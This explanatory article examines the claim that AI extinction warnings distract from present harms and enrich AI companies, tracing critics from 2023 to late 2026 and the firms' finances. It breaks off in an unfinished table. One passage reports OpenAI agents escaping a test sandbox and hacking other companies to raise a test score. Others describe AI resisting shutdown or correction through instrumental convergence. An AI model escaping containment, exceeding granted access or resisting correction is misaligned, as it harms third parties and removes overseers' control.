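# The argument that AI extinction warnings distract from Big Tech profits

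## What the argument claims and which warnings it is about

According to the distraction argument, public warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity draw attention, or regulation, away from the harm AI already does and the money large companies earn from it. Critics of the AI industry were making the argument by 2023, mainly about harm. In September 2026, after the leaders of four of the largest AI companies had endorsed slower development, left-wing writers made it again, with the companies' wealth as one of its main points.

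The emphasis on wealth is typical of economic populism, which sets ordinary people against a wealthy corporate elite and seeks to take income and power back from it. The label "populist" often comes from journalists and opponents. People who fit the description may call themselves socialists, progressives, trade unionists or, on the right, nationalists. They disagree about many things, including whether the extinction warnings are true.

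An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that philosophers use the term in this wide sense, which includes an inescapable dystopia, while most people who argue about AI mean extinction. An extinction warning is a public statement that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Present harms are damage that people already attribute to AI, such as job loss, surveillance, discrimination, higher power bills and pollution.

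### The premises

Splitting the argument into steps makes it easier to test:

1. A few firms gain greatly from AI.
2. Extinction warnings draw attention away from those gains, help to sell AI, or shape the rules for it.
3. The result serves those firms.
4. The firms mean the warnings to have that result.

Only some critics go as far as the last step.

The firms in question have different businesses. Model developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the leading AI models. Cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, rent out data-centre computing, and chipmakers, such as Nvidia and TSMC, design or make the processors. A rule that slowed the training of new models might protect a developer that is already ahead but reduce a chipmaker's sales. So a critic has to say which firm gains from a given warning, and how. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, does this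 for Anthropic, observing that the company was winning the commercial race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, had made a profit for two quarters running, and estimated its potential market at 30 trillion dollars.

The argument needs only one of the three mechanisms listed above (distraction, salesmanship or favourable rules), so evidence against one does not rule out the others. The mechanisms can also conflict. Distraction should lead governments to write fewer rules for AI, whereas the favourable-rules mechanism should lead them to write more, in a form that suits the largest firms. Economists call that outcome regulatory capture. Both could happen at once, for example if lawmakers debated licences for advanced models and left data-centre pollution alone, but a critic who alleges both should explain how they fit together.

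Swoboda and colleagues, a group made up mostly of philosophers, reconstructed the argument from news reports, blog posts and a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while they advocate self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
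- Politicians aim their bills at AI that does not yet exist.

The conclusion drawn from these effects is that extinction talk distracts from the harm AI causes today. The firms' gains are a side issue in this reconstruction. A populist would add that the public also overlooks those gains.

For each effect, the group asks whether it exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it takes anything away from work on present harms. Critics often establish only that the effect exists. Investment in AI did rise steeply after 2022, but the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could explain both the investment and the alarm. One member of the group, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised one of the warnings at issue. The group's verdicts therefore need careful checking, but its three questions are fair regardless of who asks them.

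### Intent and effect

In the intent version of the argument, firms deliberately use the warnings to divert attention. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and prominent critic of the industry, took this view in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues report that she saw the extinction story as a diversion tactic by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

In the effect version of the argument, the warnings serve the firms whatever anyone believes. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declines to guess at the executives' real views, but argues that the warnings are "highly convenient" either way because they offer a way to avoid dealing with the damage AI is already known to do.

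The intent version needs evidence of motive, from internal messages, the testimony of former staff, or a pattern of asking for rules in public while lobbying against them in private. The effect version needs evidence that press coverage, laws or investment changed after the warnings and would not have changed without them. Evidence for one version does not prove the other. An email in which an executive hoped for a diversion would not show that anybody was diverted, and press coverage of discrimination could fall without anybody having planned it.

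Swoboda and colleagues raise a difficulty for the intent version. A company that set out to frighten the public would run a serious risk, because worried voters and politicians are likely to demand more regulation now. Companies sometimes make bad bets, so this does not refute the charge, but it means a motive alone is weak evidence for it.

Both versions leave open whether the warnings are true, since a company can profit from fear of a real danger, as flood insurers do. Critics often combine the distraction argument with doubts about the danger itself. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told the newspaper *El País* in 2024 that the loss-of-control scenario was very unlikely, and also that it took the focus off things that matter now. The second claim depends on the first, because almost any attention to a remote danger is wasted, while warnings about a large and near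 one might deserve attention even if they enrich the firms. Other sceptics dispute only the danger. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the idea of an all-powerful malevolent computer, for example, is simply not to build one. His answer is not part of the distraction argument and would hold equally well if nobody made any money from AI.

### Why some researchers expect AI to escape human control

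Researchers who worry about extinction describe two main routes to it. The first is accidents and people using AI to kill. In 2022, scientists showed how easily this might happen when they turned an AI system for designing medicines to the opposite purpose, and it generated thousands of candidate chemical weapons. The second route, which gets more space in the literature, is an AI system pursuing goals that conflict with human survival, even if no person intends harm.

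In Swoboda and colleagues' account, the case for AI extinction risk begins with how hard it is to state exactly what one wants. King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat. An AI system that people train towards a stated objective may likewise end up pursuing something they never intended.

The case for extinction risk also holds that a system can reach almost any final goal more easily if it keeps running, acquires resources, becomes more capable and prevents anyone from changing its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. It implies that a system with a harmless-sounding objective could still have a reason to resist being switched off.

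In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own intelligence would get better at making further improvements. Repeating this process could lead quite quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. By the time people noticed that the system was not doing what they meant and tried to correct it, it might be able to foresee and defeat the attempt.

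In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour rejects a basic premise of this reasoning. Seymour argues that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, has no more internal goals than a thermostat. When researchers speak of a model's goal, they are describing a regularity in its output that its engineering produced. The theory then treats that description as a real inner cause that can generate further goals, such as self-preservation.

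The objection has some force against loose talk of what machines "want", but less against the practical worry about what the systems do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks without constant supervision) had broken out of the sealed system in which it was testing them and got onto the internet. To raise their score on a cybersecurity test, they then broke into the systems of Modal Labs, Hugging Face and possibly other companies. The agents had an objective, a high score, and they took access that would help them reach it, which is roughly the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. The incident supports the early steps of the case but is much weaker evidence for the last one, since these agents were far from superintelligent.

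### The warnings from 2023 to September 2026

Fear of extinction by AI is older than today's industry and, as Seymour recalls, was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015. The public warnings that critics now have in mind start on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that eventually collected 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

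The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" was about more than extinction. It asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and also whether machines should spread propaganda and take away jobs. It said such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a position that an economic populist could support. It also called for independent audits and legal liability for harm that AI causes, and cited a paper that Gebru had co-written.

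The next warning was a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) introduced it on 30 May 2023, and it ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of the leading model developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Because these executives signed, critics could now say that the people selling AI were also the people warning about it. No leader of Meta had signed. The Center also wrote that society must deal with the harms AI was already causing. This is weak evidence against the idea that the organisers wanted those harms forgotten, though it doesn't show where public attention went afterwards.

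In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a stronger demand, for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 134,000 people had signed by late 2026.

During 2026 the warnings came increasingly from inside the companies. In January, Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, described grave risks from AI while criticising "doomerism", meaning a quasi-religious way of thinking about them. In early June, Anthropic called for developers to slow or suspend their work. The escape of OpenAI's agents came to light in July, and Altman, until then a leading advocate of fast development, said that companies might have to pace it. A statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" followed a week after the disclosure. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind,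 OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that employees of the leading laboratories were asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote on X, adding that both were gambling with people's lives. Coxon argued that the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to race, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call the safety work fake.

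Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what their designers intend) at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The figure is one researcher's judgement about future systems, and Hubinger gave no calculation for it. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) notes that Hubinger considered the current risk low.

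Four days after the resignation, on Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive joined in with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. First, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer. Second, the July incident, which hurt nobody and did little economic damage, could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. Amodei feared that a similar swarm might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. That would be a disaster on a scale of hundreds of billions of dollars, but not extinction, and critics who label the essay "doom" tend to overlook the difference. The essay proposed a three-step plan for slower, supervised progress rather than a halt, and dismissed the 2023 idea of a pause because models were then too weak to teach researchers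 much about the dangers.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared, that Altman agreed by early afternoon, and that Hassabis called the direction correct that evening.

The accusations came nearly as quickly. That night David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Refusing would not be a very reliable sign of that motive, because a company could refuse to slow down alone out of sincere fear that a less careful rival would overtake it, which is the trap Coxon had described.

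On 14 September, Lennard wrote that the executives had spoken up just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. Berkowitz also saw a commercial logic. With midterm elections 51 days away and members of Congress pressing for action, putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits sincere concern about safety, since OpenAI's agents escaped and Coxon resigned in the eight weeks before Amodei's essay.

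## How the argument passed from academic critics to economic populists

### The critics of 2023

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied to the pause letter on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots", to support its case. The four researchers agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking machine-made images and text so that people can recognise them. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those proposals and turned the discussion towards imaginary digital minds.

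They listed harms that they said the letter did not address. Companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale to make products that "profit a handful of entities". Synthetic media were reproducing oppression and polluting the supply of information. Power was becoming concentrated in the hands of a few people. Their criticism goes too far, since the letter asked about propaganda and lost jobs and called for legal liability, but the letter did not address the exploitation of workers or the taking of data.

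Their main objection was that people who picture an AI system as a mind that might turn against humanity will blame the machine for harm its builders caused. The four therefore wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products put out. They also wanted people already affected by AI to have a say, including immigrants facing "digital border walls", artists whose work companies had used for profit, and gig workers. They added that academics could not decide for these people, because most academics enjoying the AI boom depend on Silicon Valley for money.

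Profit was part of the argument from the start. The four called the race towards larger models a set of decisions "driven by the profit motive", but they did not single out any company as the winner or give figures. They traced the warnings to longtermism, an ideology that gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. The signatories could therefore have sincerely believed the warnings, so the four's statement is an effect version of the argument, although Gebru spoke elsewhere that year of a deliberate diversion. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four and then chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, came closer to alleging self-interest. She told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's narrative benefited the supporters of the Future of Life Institute. Musk's foundation was one of the institute's major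 donors.

When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement two months later, critics turned their attention to who had signed it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), which appeared the next day, asked whether there was a democratic majority anywhere for building such systems at all. It recommended listening to groups that had few members among the signatories. Many people in those groups had warned for years about AI's effects on society without getting much attention.

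The scientific journal *Nature* sided with the critics in an editorial on 29 June 2023, excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial argued that extinction talk pushes countries to compete for an all-powerful technology, which brings investment to tech firms and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre on the social effects of AI, told the journal that the industry's letters were in effect determining who counts as an expert. A rebuttal, *Nature and the machines*, accused the journal of never considering the consequences of being wrong. That objection has force, because a journal that tells people to stop discussing a danger needs some view of how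 likely the danger is.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, called the warnings "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that hijacked attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. Whittaker's reasoning was about business from the outset. Whittaker argued that companies would have to change how they operate if they heeded Gebru's warnings, but not if they heeded Geoffrey Hinton's. In the art magazine springerin in 2024, Whittaker described the ghost stories as advertisements for a technology that only a handful of companies have. Whittaker reasoned that every military would want a hyper-destructive superintelligent system, and that the same companies could still tell regulators that rules on today's products would stifle innovation.

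Other critics thought the companies were distracting people on purpose. In a June 2023 tweet reported by Columbia Journalism Review, Bender said "AI bros" were screaming "Look a monster!" to hide data theft, wasted energy and biased systems, and that people should "make like Scooby-Doo and remove their mask". In Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*, Bender called the extinction statement a media stunt, and the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni said it misdirected attention towards whatever suited the companies' "narrative and business model".

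An essay in The Nation that summer contained nearly the whole case that populists would make in 2026. It credited Brian Merchant, then a technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, with the point that extinction talk is a marketing strategy. On this view, the warnings stir up interest in AI products, let established firms dictate the terms of regulation, and protect them from newcomers. As evidence, the essay cited Sam Altman, who had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union over its planned rules while proposing that only firms rich enough to invest in safety should develop AI. It concluded that Silicon Valley itself was the existential risk, and that regulation alone could not remove its drive for profit. Profits were already a minor part of the argument, and the later writers made them central.

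The argument was never limited to the industry's opponents. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a late 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects nine statements of it, including two from industry executives who cannot have meant it as an attack on corporate profit. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of people's time. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, feared that futuristic predictions would crowd out nearer challenges.

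### Power bills, jobs and a share sale

By the end of 2025 some critics were asking less about what the warnings crowd out and more about who gains from them. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* summarises an essay from that December in the magazine *Noema*. The essay mainly asks "who benefits from making us believe" that human-level AI is on its way, and it objects to spending public money on a single speculative future. It also repeats the older complaint about what the warnings crowd out, using the example of an Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm directs and whom nobody discusses.

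Data centres then gave the argument a much larger audience. They use a great deal of electricity and often water, and their neighbours can see them. On 30 August 2026, Wilkins reported in *Panicking Tech Execs Try to Pivot Message on AI Data Centers* that AI billionaires were changing their message under intense pressure. On 20 October, protesters in a nationwide walkout to "Freeze AI" held up signs at a city council meeting in Memphis, Tennessee, where a candidate for the House of Representatives was fighting Musk's company xAI. On the right, a writer for Blaze Media lists water, electricity and jobs as the main material issues in the fight over AI.

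This probably explains part of the change in content. The harms that Gebru and her colleagues described in 2023 fell mostly on particular groups, such as migrants, artists and the workers who filter violent material out of AI products. By the autumn of 2026, critics could point to electricity bills and widespread fear of job loss. These complaints suit economic populism because they set most of the public against a few companies.

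A new round of extinction warnings gave economic populists an occasion to take up the argument. TechCentral's *There are no adults in the room* (2026) reported on 11 September that safety researchers were leaving Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic, and saying that AI could kill everyone this decade. Dario Amodei's essay on slowing down appeared the next day. In 2023, executives had signed a one-sentence statement published by a non-profit. Now they were writing their own proposals, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so a critic could cite a share price alongside the warning.

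### Five versions from the autumn of 2026

Natasha Lennard's article for the news site The Intercept came out on 14 September. On 16 September, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) made the case on the news site Zeteo, which paired it with an essay by Nate Soares, an AI researcher who thinks the threat is real. The same day, Jacobin printed an essay by Seymour, which the online magazine Africa Is a Country republished as *The extinction pitch* (Seymour, 2026) and Truthdig reprinted on 22 September as *Discipline and Punish* (2026). *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) followed on 24 September in the newsletter Blood in the Machine. In These Times published *The Superintelligence Racket*, by the social theorist Alberto Toscano, dated 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

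The number of articles overstates the number of people making the argument. Three of these titles belong to one essay by Richard Seymour. Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, repeated the Zeteo argument on 15 October in Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), an interview about a new book on data centres. Goodman (2026) reposted the interview elsewhere as *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, a title that sums up what Marx wants.

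| Writer | Version | Who gains | What the writer wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennard | Effect | Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and the head of the data-analysis firm Palantir | Attention to data centres, AI in war and AI in schools |
| Marx | Intent | AI companies looking for investors | Regulation of the harm AI does now, above all to the environment |
| Seymour | Effect | OpenAI and Anthropic | Opposition aimed at the damage AI already does |
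| Merchant | Effect | OpenAI and Anthropic | Workers organised against a "tech oligarchy" |
| Toscano, In These Times | Effect, in the language of intent | Model developers, cloud companies, and the chipmakers Nvidia, TSMC and Broadcom | Refusal to accept American power as the shield against AI |

Marx makes the charge that the distraction is deliberate most plainly. Marx says the companies know that stories of rogue machines generate press and impress potential investors. In *Generative AI is a societal disaster*, published in the newsletter Disconnect, Marx calls the promotion of the machine-takeover scenario "a calculated move" that sidelined concerns about what AI was already doing. Marx adds that many people in the industry were primed to believe the scenario. This weakens the charge, because a company whose staff already believe in the danger doesn't need a plan to make them talk about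 it.

Seymour, by contrast, accepts that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the researchers whose warnings set off the September debate, speak in good faith. He argues that people who see a 10 percent chance of extinction justify continuing to build AI by that very risk, since they believe that if conscientious people don't develop it with proper constraints, worse people will develop it without them. This answers Whittaker, who in 2023 had taken it as a sign of bad faith that the people signing the warnings had the power to stop and did not use it. When Truthdig reprinted Seymour's essay, its summary left out his acceptance of the researchers' good faith and said that the threat of apocalypse "is used to misdirect both opposition and regulation".

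Seymour still thinks the sincere beliefs are profitable. The warnings haven't hurt the companies' valuations, and the essay puts Anthropic's at $965 billion. (The company began trading two months later at about $2 trillion.) Seymour also plays down the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. OpenAI had loosened the models' restrictions to test their hacking, a commercially important skill, and had connected them to software built for the purpose. On this reading, the models "did what they were instructed to do", and the incident showed only how careless OpenAI had been in its race with Anthropic. The carelessness seems real. But the instruction was to solve the test, and the models themselves found the unauthorised route to the answers, so the explanation makes the escape less mysterious but doesn't remove the problem.

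Lennard argues that the people who profit from the AI boom are probably the same people who would profit from investment in AI safety. She also admits that AI shares had fallen during the week of warnings. A short fall is weak evidence about the long run, but it counts against any simple claim that frightening talk enriches those who engage in it.

In Merchant's version of the argument, the extinction warnings compete with Donald Trump's nationalist story about AI. On 22 September Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, and that the government would now call it "super intelligence". Merchant found that Trump's story was losing to the extinction story, partly because even loyal Trump supporters saw their power bills rising and feared for their jobs. Merchant also recalls that the computer scientist John McCarthy admitted inventing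 the term "artificial intelligence" to raise money for a summer study in 1956, so the field has always used stories to attract funds.

If Merchant is right, the extinction story mainly undermined another story, one that opposed all restraint on AI companies, and a populist might count that as progress. But Merchant worries that governments will then try to deal with the danger, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will become trillion-dollar companies in the process.

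Nolan Higdon's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* (2026) gives nearly the opposite account of the companies' finances, arguing that the industry uses its grand visions to hide financial weakness as well as to escape regulation. Both accounts can be true of different companies, or of one company whose share price is high relative to its earnings. But together they change the first premise of the argument. A firm that loses money while its valuation climbs enriches its founders and early investors, and those who buy late may bear the losses.

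Toscano borrows a definition from the sociologist Charles Tilly, for whom a racketeer creates a threat and then charges people for protection from it. Tilly used the definition to compare governments with organised crime. Toscano argues that AI companies build the technology, announce that it may destroy everyone, and warn of disaster if the world does not stake everything on their project. For Toscano, the price includes accepting American imperialism as protection.

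The comparison to a protection racket works even if the danger is real, because racketeers do break the windows of shopkeepers who refuse to pay. Somebody who fears extinction could therefore accept all of Toscano's version. Marx's version depends on the extinction scenario being fantasy, and on Democracy Now! Marx called that scenario "a mix of science fiction and delusion".

Toscano's first piece of evidence is weaker. Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes the company to potential shareholders, lists risks on 93 of its 335 pages and includes a warning that AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that sell shares in the United States must disclose serious risks, and investors can sue over omissions, so the warning would probably be there whatever anybody at Anthropic hoped to gain from it.

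Toscano also focuses on the chipmakers, while the other four criticise the companies that build AI models and the people who run them. The prospectus supports this focus. Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined total of at least 276 billion dollars for computing power through the mid-2030s, and it has about 161 billion dollars in equipment leases tied to Broadcom. Industry commentators have begun to call the owners of such hardware "compute landlords". These contracts are good evidence that chipmakers and cloud companies gain from AI, but they don't show that these companies gain from the warnings, which some chip executives attack as fiercely as Toscano does.

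The writers' demands have changed along with their targets. In 2023 Gebru and her colleagues asked for documentation, disclosure and liability, which a regulator could write into a rule. Merchant's newsletter follows its essay with an excerpt from *Against Tech Oligarchy*, a book by the tech-worker organisers Clarissa Redwine and JS Tan about resistance inside the industry. Marx still wants regulation, but argues in *Don’t Fear the “Rogue” AI* (2026), a podcast with the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio, that the rules technology companies propose in response to the danger make it harder to win real remedies for present harms. Marx has also criticised the AI bill of Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, who takes the extinction warnings seriously.

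### Where the labels fail

The critics who began this argument were not all academics. Of the four who answered the pause letter, Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major were at the University of Washington, Mitchell worked for a company, and Gebru ran an independent institute. Whittaker had been a labour organiser at Google, where 3,000 employees signed her letter against a Pentagon contract for drone targeting. Google later dropped the contract. Toscano, whose version of the argument is the most openly anti-corporate in this group, is a scholar.

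"Populist" fits Merchant best, because the newsletter explicitly sets workers against an oligarchy. Lennard is also hostile to billionaires but writes as much about war and the far right as about income. Seymour is a Marxist whose essay is more about what a language model is than about who owns it.

Socialists are divided on the argument too. One day after publishing Seymour's essay, Jacobin ran Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), which criticises the many people on the left who dismiss the alarm as hype that benefits Big Tech. Phillips wants both unions and state regulation to tackle AI's dangers, and objects to treating whistleblowers as "tech bros" or manual workers as "class traitors".

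In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) had already found the same problem with the older labels, "ethics" for people who study present harms and "safety" for people who fear extinction. Each label is insulting to the other side, since extinction is an ethical question and a biased police system is a safety problem for the people it misidentifies. Members of both groups tend to think that technology companies don't take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies. They disagree mainly about how likely AI is to escape human control. People on either side of that disagreement can believe that companies profit from the warnings.

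Jeff Hauser, of the anti-corporate Revolving Door Project, fits neither group. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) proposes a way to judge the people who give the warnings. In a real emergency, people accept heavy losses to deal with the main threat, as a cancer patient accepts chemotherapy and as Russia destroyed its own food supplies to starve Napoleon's army in 1812. People who believe AI could kill everyone should therefore be ready to sacrifice some of their other preferences. The test is useful because it relies on conduct that outsiders can observe, but a sincere person may fail it by refusing a particular sacrifice that they think would not reduce the danger.

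## Who gains from AI, and populist proposals to share the gains

Every version of the distraction argument starts from the premise that a few firms gain greatly from AI. Figures for late 2026 support this, but the firms gain in different ways. Revenue is what customers pay a company, profit is what remains after costs, and the value of its shares depends on what investors expect it to earn in future. A company can multiply its revenue, lose billions and still make its shareholders rich, as Anthropic did in 2026. Anyone who wants to share the gains therefore has to choose between revenue, profit and share value.

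### From a subscription to a chip

Many customers buy Claude, Anthropic's AI model, through an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keeps a fee and passes the rest on to Anthropic. According to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), such sales made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic then pays the same three companies, among others, for the computing power that Claude runs on. These companies spend a large part of their budgets on processors, above all from Nvidia. Nvidia designs its processors but pays TSMC in Taiwan to make them, and it buys memory chips from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron.

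Much of the profit from AI goes to chipmakers. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier and up from $96.2 billion in the previous quarter. Data centre sales made up $107.6 billion of it. Of every $100 in revenue, Nvidia spent about $25 making its products and $8 on research and running the company, leaving $67 in operating profit. Net profit for the quarter was $65.3 billion.

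The largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, supplied $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The remaining $47.5 billion, almost triple the figure a year earlier, came from smaller AI cloud firms, industry and other businesses. Nvidia's revenue therefore depends a little less on a few rich buyers than it did in 2025.

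These figures warrant caution because Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reported in November that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage, its precise focus is unclear, and it may end without charges.

*South Korea plans future fund from chip tax windfall* (Stan, 2026) gives a forecast that the Korean memory makers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix will together make an operating profit of more than 600 trillion won (around $400 billion) in 2026, up from roughly 90 trillion won the year before. Nvidia would make less, about $310 billion in a year at the rate of its latest quarter. Not all of the Korean profit comes from AI, since Samsung also makes telephones and televisions, but demand for AI memory explains most of the jump.

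Model developers, at the other end of the chain, take in far less and spend more than they earn. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Even without the costs that the adjusted figure leaves out, OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it received.

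Anthropic's accounts are harder to interpret. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, five times the revenue. But $72.4 billion of that loss was "fair-value" charges, which involve no cash payment. Such charges typically arise when a company has promised investors shares at a price set earlier, for example through notes they can convert into shares. As the company's value rises, so does the value of the promise, and the company must record the increase as a loss. Much of Anthropic's reported loss therefore probably came from a rise in the company's value.

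Even excluding those charges, Anthropic lost about $8.3 billion in the half-year. Karpf's claim that the company had been profitable for two straight quarters by September can be right only under a narrower measure of profit, or if the two quarters include the summer.

Most of the leaders who warn of extinction run companies that lose money, while Nvidia, Samsung and SK hynix make the largest profits and do not issue such warnings. Google is the main exception, because it is very profitable and the head of its AI laboratory, Demis Hassabis, signed the 2023 statement.

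### Gains that can disappear

A model developer's owners gain mainly through the value of their shares, which can fall fast even when business is good. IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026) reports that Nvidia's market value fell from about $5.88 trillion at its peak to $4.31 trillion by 9 November. Jensen Huang, the company's founder and chief executive, resigned three days later. On 17 November Nvidia announced its record quarter, and its shares fell 23 per cent that week.

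Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'*, reports that the board reinstated Huang on 23 November and the shares rose 33 per cent in a day. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had lost roughly $8 trillion in the six weeks after its record on 6 October, and regained about $3 trillion that Monday. The selloff had begun with doubts about whether companies would ever earn back the billions they had put into AI, and the one-day rally did not resolve them.

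A handful of companies now make up so much of the stock market that their losses spread to everyone who owns shares, including people who never chose to invest in AI. This supports the populist premise. But critics who use peak valuations to measure the firms' gains will overstate those gains.

### Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November 2026 shows how the gains from AI are divided among a model developer, its founders and its suppliers. The shares sold for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 estimated in Anthropic's *S-1/A-3* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any initial public offering and more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. The banks that ran it earned $550 million in fees, according to In These Times.

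The total grew afterwards. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares to the public, which at $83 each comes to about $93.5 billion. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately to industry suppliers, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC.

Reported valuations of Anthropic vary widely because they refer to different times. The listing price implied about $1.5 trillion. Shares opened at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and trading briefly lifted the valuation above $2 trillion. *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (Gulf News, 2026) reports a smaller rise for the first day. By 3 December the price was $122.14 and the valuation nearly $2.2 trillion (ABC Bourse, *Anthropic s'envole de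 plus de 9%*, 2026). These totals appear to include shares that Anthropic has yet to issue, for example to holders of convertible notes. Existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the listing price.

Amazon and Google gained more from the listing than Anthropic raised. The table compares what they had invested with what their shares were worth at $83, and lists the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with each of them and with Microsoft. The Microsoft contract figure comes from In These Times, and Microsoft's 2025 pledge comes from Fortune (2026). The other figures come from Lichtenberg.

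| Company | Money put into Anthropic | Share of Anthropic | Worth at $83 a share | Anthropic's minimum spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
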